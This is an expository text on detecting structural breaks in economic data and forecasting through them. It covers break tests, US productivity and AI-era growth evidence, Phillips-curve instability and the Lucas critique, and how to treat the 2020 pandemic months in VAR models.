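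According to *A Unified Approach to Structural Change Tests* (Zeileis, 2005), tests of this family usually don't assume a particular pattern of change. This makes a plot of the running sum a good way to explore data. But when the residuals come from the whole record, the sum must return to zero at the end, so a recent break produces only a small peak.

Richard Quandt suggested a more direct approach in 1960, which is to calculate Chow's F at every possible break date and take the largest value. In the example, F is 6, 4, 12, 4 and 6 for breaks after years 2 to 6. The date with the largest F is also an estimate of when the break happened, because splitting the record there leaves the smallest SSE.

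The largest F needs a higher critical value than F at a single date chosen beforehand. When nothing has changed, F at a single chosen date exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Searching the middle 70% of a long record gives F many chances to exceed 3.84, and it does so at one or more dates about 40% of the time. Researchers normally leave out the first and last 15% because one of the two estimates would depend on very few observations there. In 1993 Donald Andrews calculated the critical value that brings false alarms back to 5%. For one parameter it is roughly 8.7, so the two averages have to differ by almost three standard errors instead of two. At the 1% level it is 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a known date.

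Even these higher critical values can be too low. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient regression for forecasting US GDP, using quarterly data for 1960–2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. He then ran a bootstrap, simulating many series with constant coefficients and noise as large as the actual residuals, and recording the largest statistic in each. The statistic reached 27 in more than 10% of the simulated series, so the apparent break was not significant even at the 5% level. Boldea and Hall recommend always getting the critical values from a bootstrap.

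The Chow and largest-F tests are tests for a jump in the parameter. Jukka Nyblom's 1989 test is for drift, and models the parameter as a random walk that moves a little in each period. It uses the same running sum of residuals as CUSUM, but averages its square over all dates instead of taking the peak. In the example, the squares add up to 54. Dividing by n times the SSE (8 × 12) gives 0.56, which is above the 5% critical value of 0.46.

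| Test | Change it is designed for | Statistic in the example | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | Jump at a known date | 12 | 5.99 |
| Chow predictive | Any large errors after a known date | 3.75 | 9.12 |
| CUSUM | No particular pattern | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Largest F | One jump at an unknown date | 12 | 8.7 |
| Nyblom | Drift | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The last three critical values apply to long records and are only a rough guide for eight observations. Still, on the same data, three of the five tests reject a constant parameter and two do not. A researcher who runs all five and reports only one that rejects is searching for a result, just like one who tries every possible date for the change.

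### Several breaks in one record

US productivity growth has slowed and recovered more than once, and a test for a single break is poorly suited to this pattern. Suppose growth is 3% for 20 years, 1.5% for the next 20 and 3% again for the last 20. Splitting the record at the first break compares 3% with an average of 2.25%, a difference of 0.75 percentage points, which is half the true change. Splitting it at the second break gives the same difference.

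Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest SSE, subject to a minimum segment length. The researcher first tests no breaks against one or more. If no breaks is rejected, the researcher tests one break against two, then two against three, until a test fails to reject the smaller number. With the usual minimum of 15% of the record per segment, at most five breaks fit. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of the five tests, so that the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

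Forecasters mainly need to find the most recent break. Hansen's shortcut is to test the whole record, split it if the test rejects constant parameters, and repeat with the later part until the test no longer rejects.

Van Norden cites Luca Benati, who used Bai–Perron tests and found "surprisingly little" evidence of breaks in US productivity growth, despite its history of slowdowns and revivals. Benati pointed out that gradual drift would explain this, and then estimated models in which the trend drifts. His 90% interval for the US trend at the end of the record was 1.6 percentage points wide. That is about twice the gap between growth rates of 1.5% and 2.3%, which makes a large difference in a ten-year projection.

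### Hansen's study of durable-goods manufacturing

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied tests for unknown dates to US manufacturers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery. His data were monthly and ran from early 1947 to April 2001. They measured growth in industrial production relative to labour hours, and his model related each month's growth to the previous month's:

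growth(t) = α + ρ × growth(t−1) + ε(t)

The long-run average in this model is α/(1 − ρ), so a change in either coefficient can change the trend. According to van Norden's summary, Hansen found significant evidence of a break in the mid-1990s, around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. He found no break in the early 1970s, when most accounts say the postwar slowdown began.

Different methods give different dates for the same data. strucchange's *US Labor Productivity*, a page from the manual of a statistical software package, fits Hansen's model with up to five breaks:

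| Number of breaks | Best-fitting dates |
|---|---|
| 1 | December 1981 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 |
| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 |
| 5 | August 1956, July 1965, September 1973, December 1981, May 1991 |

The 1981 break disappears when the model allows two breaks and comes back when it allows four. No estimated break falls in 1994 or 1997, and none could, because each segment must contain at least 15% of the record. The record has 650 months, so the last segment must have at least 97, and the latest possible break is in March 1993.

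It is unclear whether there was a break. Allowing one reduces the SSE by just under 3%, which gives a test statistic of about 18 for the two coefficients together, well above the largest-F test's 5% critical value of about 12. The manual also reports the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the improvement in fit against a penalty for each extra number in the model. By this criterion the best model has no breaks, because the penalty for the three numbers a break adds (two coefficients and a date) slightly exceeds the improvement in fit.

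### How precisely a test can date a break

Bai also derived a confidence interval for the date of a break. For a shift of D in an average, when the noise has variance s², the 95% interval extends about 11 × s²/D² observations on either side of the estimated date. If annualised quarterly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the interval for a shift of two points extends about 25 quarters, or six years, each way. For a shift of one point, it extends 99 quarters, or almost 25 years. A longer record does not narrow the interval, because observations far from the break carry no information about exactly when it happened.

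These intervals are probably too narrow. Eo and Morley (2015) trace this problem through several earlier studies. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller found that the intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small or moderate, and proposed another method. In Hansen's GDP regression, the estimated break date was the fourth quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while Elliott and Müller's ran from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011, a span of 30 years that excludes the estimated date. When Hansen tested for a break in the variance of GDP growth, where the change was much larger, Bai's interval covered three quarters and Elliott and Müller's covered 13 years.

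### Breaks found years late

Recent breaks matter most to a forecaster and are the hardest to detect. If the noise in quarterly growth has a standard deviation of three percentage points and the earlier record is unlimited, a test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting a one-point shift at a known date only after about 35 quarters, or nearly nine years. If the date is unknown and the critical value is 8.7, the test needs about 78 quarters, or nearly 20 years, and by then the growth rate may well have changed again.

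Tests can detect a large, sudden change within months. Zeileis applied two tests to monthly counts of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain, where a seat-belt law took effect on 31 January 1983. Both tests use monitoring, in which the user estimates a model from a stable period and adds up its errors as new data arrive, until the total crosses a boundary. One test had two alternative boundaries, and all three versions signalled a change between June and August 1983.

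The strucchange manual does the same with Hansen's data. It uses 1964–79 as the stable period and starts monitoring in January 1980. The test signals a change in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with the other. If the change happened in 1994, the delay was between four and six years.

Economists who followed the US figures at the time took about as long. According to van Norden, Kevin Stiroh had data up to the third quarter of 1998 and still thought it too early to say whether the long slowdown was over. Rochelle Edge and colleagues later found that economists' estimates of long-run growth hardly moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000, although most researchers now date the acceleration to the mid-1990s. Growth slowed again around 2005, so forecasters adopted the higher rate only about halfway through the revival.

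Revisions to the data add to the delay. Van Norden measured their effect in Canada by taking each quarterly version of the figures for output per worker published from 1990 to 2009 and testing it for a recent change in trend. Each test therefore used only the numbers available at the time. He used a test by Andrews that works near the end of a record. It compares the last few residuals with every earlier run of the same length, and like Chow's predictive test, it can indicate a break when the data have only become noisier. Because Canadian growth had become less volatile in 1987, he rescaled the data before testing.

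Signs of a break appeared mostly around recessions and often vanished within a year. The evidence for a change in early 1999 looked strong until May 2002, when a revision of GDP removed all of it. More often, revised data showed strong evidence of a break that the original figures had not. That is not surprising, since revisions raised four-year average growth rates by as much as 0.5 percentage points and lowered them by as much as 0.8. With hundreds of tests, some were bound to be significant by chance. When van Norden used a version of the test that allows for the search over dates, only the start of 2001 and the end of 2008 stood out.

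He also simulated how long detection takes. A lasting change of 0.7 points showed up within five years about half the time, and a change of 1.4 points showed up within two years slightly more than half the time. The simulations did not include revisions, so real delays are probably longer. The last two US business cycles differed by 0.8 points, which is close to the smaller of these changes.

### The probability of a high-growth regime

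Regime-switching models give a probability instead of a yes-or-no result. In a simple version, trend growth takes one of two values, high or low. The economy stays in the same regime in most quarters and occasionally switches. The model uses past data to estimate both growth rates and the chance of a switch, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of the high-growth regime each quarter.

Suppose the two rates are 3% and 1.5%, with noise of three points. A quarter with growth of x multiplies the odds of the high regime by

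exp[(3 − 1.5) × (x − 2.25) / 3²]

where 2.25 is the midpoint between the rates. Starting from even odds, a quarter of 4.9% growth raises the probability to 61%, and one of 0.8% lowers it to 44%. A single quarter moves the probability only a little, and it takes a run of good quarters to get close to certainty.

In the tests above, a break is permanent, but a regime can end, which matters in a ten-year projection. If the chance of a switch were 2% a quarter in either direction, a forecaster who was certain that the high-growth regime had begun should still expect the economy to spend about two and a half of the next ten years in the low-growth one.

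The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) applied a model of this type to US data up to the end of 2025. The estimated probability of being in the high-growth regime was 57% with labour productivity and 21% with total factor productivity, which measures output relative to capital and labour together. Labour productivity, or output per hour, can rise simply because workers have more equipment, and businesses have been investing heavily in computing for artificial intelligence. Total factor productivity removes that effect and has grown more slowly.

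The Fed's chart of past probabilities shows both measures indicating high growth by the mid-1990s, but these are full-sample estimates, calculated with data up to 2025, so nobody could have had them in 1995. To see how the model would have performed then, the economists reran it with data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising, and the one from labour productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive. These 1997 results are the fair comparison for the 57%, because a probability for the latest quarter also has no later data behind it. Even the rerun involved some look-ahead, because it used figures that statisticians had revised after 1997.

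The San Francisco economists see the resemblance as grounds for cautious optimism, because productivity growth did revive in the 1990s. But that is only one episode, and judging how well such mixed signals predict faster growth would also require counting the times when no revival followed.

At least one regime model's estimates for a single quarter have changed sharply over time. James Kahn and Robert Rich built the model for US productivity, and the New York Fed published regular updates. Van Norden tracked its probability that growth had been in the low state in the first quarter of 2006. That probability was well under 10% in September 2006, over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% in March 2010. He objected that the model treats any change as a return to an earlier regime, and that its probabilities leave out the uncertainty in its estimated parameters. The first objection applies to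 any two-regime model. If artificial intelligence produced a growth rate the US had never had, such a model could only classify it as one of the two rates estimated from past data.

### The evidence from 2026

Industry data help to show whether a pickup has a common cause. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin by Çakır Melek and Miller (February 2026), compares the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025 with the 2010s. Annual productivity growth rose from 1.2% to 2.5%, but a small group of industries accounted for most of the gain. When industries' contributions are added up from lowest to highest, the total stays below zero until about 64% of the economy is included. Retail trade, information, professional services and real estate were the largest contributors, as they had been before the pandemic.

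Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, and differences in adoption accounted for about 19% of the variation. But adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s, which is the relevant measure for identifying a new trend. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using less AI. Çakır Melek and Miller think that AI may still be spreading, as computers were early in the last productivity revival. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with three years of strong growth in a few industries.

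The rise from 1.2% to 2.5% is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of three percentage points, the standard error of the difference between a 40-quarter average and a 12-quarter average is about one point. F is then about 1.7, below even the critical value of 3.84 for a known break date. That value applies only if the date was chosen without looking at the data. The starting quarter coincides with the arrival of popular AI tools, but by 2026 anyone could also see that growth had picked up around then, so the right critical value is higher than 3.84.

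By May 2026, US labour productivity growth over the previous year had reached 2.9%. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, estimated the trend at 2.5%, compared with less than 2% in 2009–19. He used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to the data. The filter does not test whether the trend has changed, and the last few points on the curve can shift considerably as new quarters are added.

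The third-quarter figures show how much revisions can matter. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first put growth over the year at 2.1%. On 8 December the Bureau raised that to 2.4%, and raised the quarter's annualised growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020, mostly because output was higher than first estimated. In the two-regime example, starting from even odds, that revision alone would raise the probability of high growth from 56% to 61%.

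The Bureau's averages allow a rough test with more data. Growth was 1.5% over the 48 quarters to the end of 2019 and 2.3% over the 27 quarters since. With noise of three points, the standard error of the difference is 0.72, so the gap of 0.8 points is only 1.1 standard errors, which is too small to qualify as a break under any test in this section. The trend may still have changed, because a true shift of 0.8 points would usually escape detection in a record this short. Average growth since 2007 is 1.8%. A budget office that projects 2.3% instead of 1.8% will expect output to be 5% higher after ten years, and the productivity data alone are not yet enough to show which rate is the better forecast.

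## US inflation and the reasons an estimated relation stops holding

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in Britain over nearly a century and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon used this relation, known as the Phillips curve, to forecast US price inflation from the unemployment rate. Such a forecast relies on a slope and an intercept as well as an average, and the slope or the intercept can change. For US inflation, unlike for the productivity data, economists have a worked-out theory of why the parameters should change when policy does.

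### The slope and intercept of the Phillips curve

In US data for 1959–69, high unemployment was followed by low inflation over the next year. In data for 1970–99 there is almost no relation, according to Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, an account of research at the Minneapolis Fed. The 1970s had brought high unemployment and high inflation together. Economists responded with a version that forecasts the *change* in inflation:

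change in inflation over the next year = b × (natural rate − unemployment)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. Data for 1960–83 put it at about 6%, and the Phillips curve fitted to those data forecast that inflation would rise by 0.6 percentage points at 5% unemployment and by one point at 4%. A curve fitted to 1984–99 data forecast a rise of only a quarter of a point at 4%. The intercept, which is the natural rate multiplied by the steepness of the curve, changed too. The San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* gives changes in expected inflation, the make-up of the labour force and productivity as possible reasons.

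The evidence that the Phillips curve flattened is weak, although the estimated change is large. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, estimated the effect of unemployment on the next quarter's change in inflation, allowing for recent inflation. The coefficient went from −0.37 (standard error 0.26) in 1960–83 to −0.10 (standard error 0.15) in 1984–2004. The difference is only 0.9 times its standard error, and a Chow test does not reject a constant slope.

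Estimating the natural rate is another source of look-ahead. Stock and Watson measured unemployment relative to a slow-moving trend, which they calculated once with later data included and once with only the data available at the time. Unemployment significantly helped to predict inflation after 1984 when the trend included later data (p < 0.01), but not when it used only the data available at the time (p = 0.29). An economist looking back can therefore find a Phillips curve that was of little use to a forecaster in that period.

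### Why a change of policy changes the coefficients

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that coefficients estimated under one policy will generally be wrong under another, because people adapt their decisions to the policy they expect. In his Phillips-curve example, each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises more than it expected, the firm can't tell whether customers want more of its product or all prices are rising. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Adding up all firms gives

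output above normal = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and the central bank has kept inflation at about 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data will find a stable line:

output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The line seems to imply that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal, so the central bank raises average inflation to 6%. Output rises at first. But as people come to expect 6% inflation, the intercept falls from −1 to −3 and output returns to normal. Anyone still using the old line to infer inflation from output will then forecast 2% inflation every year, which is four points too low.

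In this example the slope stays at 0.5, but a new policy can change the slope too. In Lucas's model, the parameter *a* depends on how much of an unexpected price rise firms attribute to their own product. If surprises in the general price level and in the prices of individual products have the same variance, firms attribute half of the rise to their own product. If an erratic policy triples the variance of surprises in the general price level, firms attribute only a quarter of the rise to their own product, and *a* falls by half.

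Lucas also explained why the models of the time showed a permanent trade-off between inflation and output. Economists tested for one by adding up the coefficients on current and past inflation. If half of any rise in inflation normally carries over to the next period, the coefficients in the example are 0.5 and −0.25, which sum to 0.25. That sum would suggest a lasting gain in output from higher inflation, even though the model has none.

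Lucas aimed the argument at policy analysis and thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts. Forecasters already protected themselves by re-estimating their equations often and adjusting the intercepts when recent errors all had the same sign. He named exceptions, such as a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary. The surcharge would immediately change the share of after-tax income that people spend, and so make even short-term forecasts less accurate.

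The early 1980s gave the argument some support. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought inflation down from nearly 15% to below 5% in three years, and unemployment rose by almost 5 percentage points. A relation estimated on 1960s data predicted a rise of 8 points, according to *The Phillips Curve* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets). The rise would be smaller than predicted if people partly believed the Fed's commitment to reducing inflation and lowered their expectations. But this is only one episode, and a forecast from such old data could have been wrong for other reasons.

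### Relations that survive a change of policy

Lucas showed that coefficients can change with policy, but how much they change is an empirical question. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them confirming his critique.

Ericsson and Irons favour a test of what econometricians call super exogeneity. The researcher estimates two equations, one for the relation of interest and one for a variable that drives it, such as an interest rate that the central bank controls. If the parameters of the second equation change when policy changes and those of the first do not, the relation has held through the kind of change that was expected to alter it. Ericsson and Irons illustrate the test with the demand for money in the UK, and report that numerous other studies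 reached the same result for other relations.

Like the break tests for productivity, these tests can miss sizeable changes. A relation that holds through a change of policy can also still break for other reasons, such as the new checking accounts that disrupted forecasts of UK money in the 1980s.

Lucas proposed modeling people's expectations explicitly, so that the remaining parameters would describe things policy doesn't change, such as tastes and technology. This has not reliably produced stable models. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones and fitted the data less well. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a parameter is constant just because it should be in theory.

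### The forecast that inflation will not change

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared Phillips-curve forecasts with the naive rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They tested three models on 1984–99: the textbook curve, one that added past values of unemployment and inflation, and one that replaced unemployment with an index built from 85 economic indicators. By Clement's account, the naive rule was 88% more accurate than the textbook curve, about as accurate as the model with past values, and at least 4% more accurate than the index model. The Federal Reserve's own staff forecasts, which also draw on judgement, were about as accurate as the naive rule over 1984–96. The forecasts were no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

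Stock and Watson repeated the comparison over a longer period, using a pseudo-out-of-sample test with an expanding window starting in 1960. Their benchmark was an *autoregression*, which forecasts a variable from its own past values. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters.

| Forecast | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
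| Autoregression | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Naive rule | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |

Phillips curve forecasts went from the most accurate to the least accurate of the methods compared, even though their errors fell by more than half. Inflation had become less volatile, so every method improved, but the Phillips curve improved least. Someone who looked only at its errors would have concluded that it was working better than before and missed its decline relative to the other methods.

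The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. After 1984 the naive rule's mean squared forecast error was 0.89 times the autoregression's, but the standard error of that ratio is 0.18. The rule also did worse than the autoregression at forecasting one quarter ahead. Stock and Watson concluded in a later survey, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, that Phillips curve forecasts are better than a good forecast from past inflation alone in some periods and worse in others.

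Relations between other US economic series are often unstable too. In 1996 Stock and Watson tested 76 monthly US series, and the 5,700 relations in which one series helps to forecast another, and found widespread instability. Models with drifting parameters had only limited success in improving the forecasts.

### A model with a drifting trend and changing variances

Stock and Watson's 2007 model has no unemployment in it. It splits inflation into a trend and temporary noise:

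inflation(t) = trend(t) + η(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + ε(t)

The trend is a random walk, so a shock ε lasts, whereas a shock η is gone the next quarter. Nobody observes the trend directly. The forecaster updates an estimate of it each quarter:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest inflation − old estimate)

The estimate is also the forecast for every later quarter. The best weight w depends on whether lasting or temporary shocks are larger. The forecaster should follow surprises closely if most of them last, and largely ignore them otherwise.

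In 1960–83 the standard deviation of the lasting shocks was 0.91 percentage points and that of the temporary ones was 0.66, which makes w nearly three quarters. In 1984–2004 they were 0.26 and 0.61, which makes w about a third. Only the standard deviation of the lasting shocks changed significantly. Inflation therefore became less persistent in the sense that lasting shocks accounted for much less of its movement, although the effects of those shocks still lasted.

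A single break in 1984 is a crude description, so Stock and Watson let both variances drift. The logarithm of each variance follows its own random walk, and a typical quarterly step multiplies or divides the variance by about 1.6. When surprises keep pushing inflation in the same direction, the estimated variance of lasting shocks rises, and w rises with it. Surprises that reverse at once count as noise. The estimated standard deviation of lasting shocks was around 0.5 in the 1950s and 1960s, nearly 1.5 in the 1970s and below 0.2 by 2004, when w had fallen to about 0.15.

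The naive rule gives each of the last four quarters a weight of 25%. It did well when w was around 0.35, because the weights on those quarters are then 35%, 23%, 15% and 10%, which produce similar forecasts. But with w at 0.75, as in the 1970s, the latest quarter alone gets a weight of 75%.

The next table compares four-quarter forecasts by mean squared forecast error, with the autoregression's error set to 1.

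| Forecast | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Trend model, w fixed at 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Trend model, w fixed at 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Trend model, ten-year rolling window | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Trend model, drifting variances | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Each fixed weight works well in the period it came from, and the model with drifting variances nearly matches the better fixed weight in both periods. But the fixed weights are full-sample estimates, and Stock and Watson also used the whole record to set how fast the variances drift, so only the naive rule and the rolling window are fair tests of what a forecaster could have done at the time. The rolling window did worse than the naive rule mainly in the late 1980s, when the right weight was changing quickly and the window still contained a lot of older data.

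In 1977, Charles Nelson and William Schwert published a similar model with parameters estimated from 1953–71 data. Its forecasts for 1984–2004 were the best in 11 of 16 combinations of price index and forecast horizon. Lasting shocks to inflation had become small again, so parameters from the 1950s and 1960s suited the 1990s better than parameters from the 1970s did.

The same approach works for slopes. A *time-varying-parameter model* lets each coefficient follow a random walk, so old observations gradually lose influence. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, cite a study in which such a model, which also let variances change, forecast inflation, unemployment and the interest rate better than models with constant coefficients, even ones that were re-estimated regularly. They say that testing for a break and then re-estimating generally produces poor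 forecasts, again because the estimates are too imprecise.

### Shifts in level and shifts in slope

An autoregression with one past value shows why, as Clements and Hendry found, a shift in a long-run average does much more damage to forecasts than a change in slope that leaves the average alone:

y(t) = c + ρ × y(t−1) + ε(t)

In this example, c is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the variance of ε is 1, so the long-run average is c/(1 − ρ) = 2. A forecaster knows these values exactly and forecasts 1 + 0.5 × y(t−1). Then the parameters change, but she keeps using the same formula. The table gives her expected squared error one period ahead, once the series has settled around its new average. The last column gives the error for a forecaster who repeats the latest value.

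| Change | New c | New ρ | New average | Old model | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average only | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| Slope, same average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Slope, same intercept | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.11 |

When the average rises to 6, the old model forecasts 4 from a value of 6 and is two points too low on average. When only the slope changes, its error is 0.3 times the difference between y and 2. Because y is above 2 as often as below it, these errors average zero and add only 0.25 to the mean squared error.

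In the last row, the slope changes by the same amount, but the intercept does not offset it, and the average shifts to 5. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this change in the average an induced shift. A change in slope is therefore harmless only if the intercept offsets it, and there is no particular reason for that to happen in a real economy.

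Hendry (2005) points out that a shift in level also makes a model forecast movement in the wrong direction. After the average rises from 2 to 6, the series climbs on average to 4, then 5, then 5.5. From 4, the old model forecasts a fall to 3, because its average is still 2. The model therefore makes a long run of errors with the same sign. Forecasts of US inflation showed such runs. Rossi notes that those by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades after 1980.

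### Forecasting from the latest level

Using the latest value as the forecast protects against level shifts because it doesn't rely on a long-run average, but it also treats all the noise in that value as permanent. In the example, it raises the squared error by a third if nothing has changed and reduces it by 73% if the average has shifted by four points.

Forecasters can also keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast. If the model was two points too low last time, they add two points. This removes the bias from the second period after the shift onward, but each forecast then also contains the previous period's noise, so the squared error is 2 instead of 1. Adding the average of the last four errors lowers it to 1.25, but the correction then takes four periods to reach full size. Lucas credited this kind of intercept adjustment with making the actual forecasts of one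 leading model, the Wharton model, better than those from its published equations.

Re-estimating a simple model can have a similar effect by accident. If half the record has an average of 2 and the other half an average of 6, a single autoregression fitted to all of it will have a slope of about 0.875 instead of the true 0.5, because the shift in level looks like persistence. From a value of 6 it forecasts 5.75, only a quarter of a point too low. Castle and colleagues say this is why a crude autoregression gave good forecasts of UK GDP after the 2020 lockdowns, despite fitting the earlier data very badly.

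None of these methods helps with the first error. If the average shifts from 2 to 4 between the forecast and the outcome, the old model and the latest value both still forecast 2 on average. Stock and Watson's estimates indicate how much such later shifts matter for inflation. In 1960–83 their model's expected squared error four quarters ahead was 1.99, of which 1.57 came from shocks to the trend that had not yet occurred when the forecast was made. Uncertainty about the current trend contributed 0.32, so a better estimate of the trend could have removed at most a sixth of the error. After 1984 the total was 0.35, and the two sources contributed 0.13 each.

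### Inflation after 2021

US consumer prices rose 0.6% in the year to June 2020. Inflation reached 9.1% two years later, then fell to 3.0% a year after that. The table applies two of the rules in this section to those years, using official figures for consumer prices and unemployment. The old Phillips curve is the one estimated on 1960–83 data, with a natural rate of 6% and a slope of 0.6.

| Forecast made in | Unemployment | Naive rule | Old Phillips curve | Inflation over the next year |
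|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 11.0% | 0.6% | −2.4% | 5.4% |
| June 2021 | 5.9% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| June 2022 | 3.6% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 3.0% |
| June 2023 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| June 2024 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

The root mean squared error is 5.2 percentage points for the Phillips curve and 3.8 for the naive rule. A constant forecast of 2%, the Federal Reserve's target for a slightly different price index, would have had an error of 3.6 points. Five forecasts are far too few to rank the methods. The naive rule missed the rise in inflation and then forecast that the peak rate would continue. The rule adapts to shifts in the level of inflation, but this helped little because the higher level did not last.

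Updating the natural rate from 6% to 4.5% would not have corrected the Phillips curve's forecasts. In June 2021 the curve would have forecast a fall in inflation, which instead rose by 3.7 points. In June 2022 it would have forecast a rise, but inflation fell by 6.1 points. The flatter curve estimated after 1984 would have made smaller errors, but only because its forecasts are closer to the naive rule's.

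The forecast from Stock and Watson's trend model would have depended heavily on w, the weight on the latest quarter's inflation. Suppose the estimated trend is 2% and inflation then runs at 8% for four quarters. The estimate rises to 4.9% with the 2004 weight of 0.15, and to almost 8% with the 1970s weight of 0.75. A model with drifting variances would have started near the low weight and raised it as the surprises accumulated. Raising the weight is the right response to a lasting rise in inflation, but here it would have pushed the forecast up shortly before inflation fell.

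Between June 2022 and June 2023, inflation fell by six points while unemployment stayed at 3.6%. In the early 1980s, inflation fell by about ten points and unemployment rose by almost five. One explanation for the difference, suggested by Lucas's argument, is that people in 2022 still expected inflation to return to about 2%, so the intercept of the Phillips curve had hardly moved. Inflation could also have fallen because pandemic shortages and the jump in energy prices ended, with expectations playing a small part. The two explanations are hard to separate using inflation and unemployment alone, but they have different implications for the next surge. If expectations held inflation down, a forecaster can count on a similar return to 2% only while people still trust the central bank to achieve it.

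## Economic forecasts after March 2020 and the choice of how much history to use

In April 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by about 10 percentage points, to 14.7%. In a typical month it changes by about 0.1 points. Employment, consumer spending and industrial output also moved by record amounts, and forecasters had to decide what to do with these few months of data. The months stay in a ten-year rolling window until 2030 and in an expanding window permanently.

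Many economic forecasters use a *vector autoregression* (VAR), which has a separate equation to forecast each variable from recent values of itself and all the others. For example, next month's unemployment might depend on unemployment, employment, spending and prices in each of the past 13 months. These models have many coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used seven monthly US series with 13 past values of each, which makes 92 coefficients per equation, and estimated them from about 31 years of data.

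A much smaller model shows how a few months can take over an estimate. Suppose that a forecaster predicts next month's change in unemployment as a slope times this month's change, and that 360 ordinary months with changes of about 0.1 points give a slope of 0.2. The squares of those changes add up to 3.6. Unemployment then rises by 0.7 points in March 2020 and by 10 in April. With that one extra pair of months, the least-squares slope becomes

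(0.2 × 3.6 + 0.7 × 10) / (3.6 + 0.7²) = 1.9

and the model forecasts a further rise of 19 points in May and 36 in June. Unemployment actually fell by 1.4 points in May. Adding that month moves the slope to −0.06, because least squares weights each month by the square of its change, and April alone now has about 24 times the weight of all the earlier months together.

### Keeping, dropping or down-weighting the extreme months

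Lenza and Primiceri's much larger model failed in a similar way. When they treated March, April and May 2020 like any other months, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew without limit instead of fading, and the forecasts were unreasonable.

The simplest remedy is to leave the pandemic months out of the estimation. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) estimated the coefficients of an existing model of eleven US series from data up to January 2020 only, but started each forecast from the latest figures. They published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so the forecasts could not have used later data.

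The forecasts made in the second quarter of 2020 were poor. In April the data did not yet show how severe the downturn was. By June they did, but the old coefficients implied that the effects of such a shock would fade very slowly, so the forecasts were too pessimistic. From July onwards the model was about as accurate as the median forecaster in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that. Choosing those four months involves hindsight, since nobody in June 2020 could know that the extreme readings were about to end.

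Lenza and Primiceri kept the months but gave them a larger error variance. In their model

y(t) = c + B₁y(t−1) + … + B₁₃y(t−13) + s(t)ε(t)

y(t) is the list of seven variables, the B's are tables of coefficients, and s(t) multiplies the size of the shocks. It equals 1 in every month before March 2020. The estimates for March, April and May were about 17, 70 and 20. The method weights each month by 1/s², so April 2020 counts for 1/4,900 of an ordinary month. Treating the months as normal corresponds to s = 1, and dropping them corresponds to an infinite s. With values as large as these, the estimated relations between the variables were very similar to those from a model without the three months.

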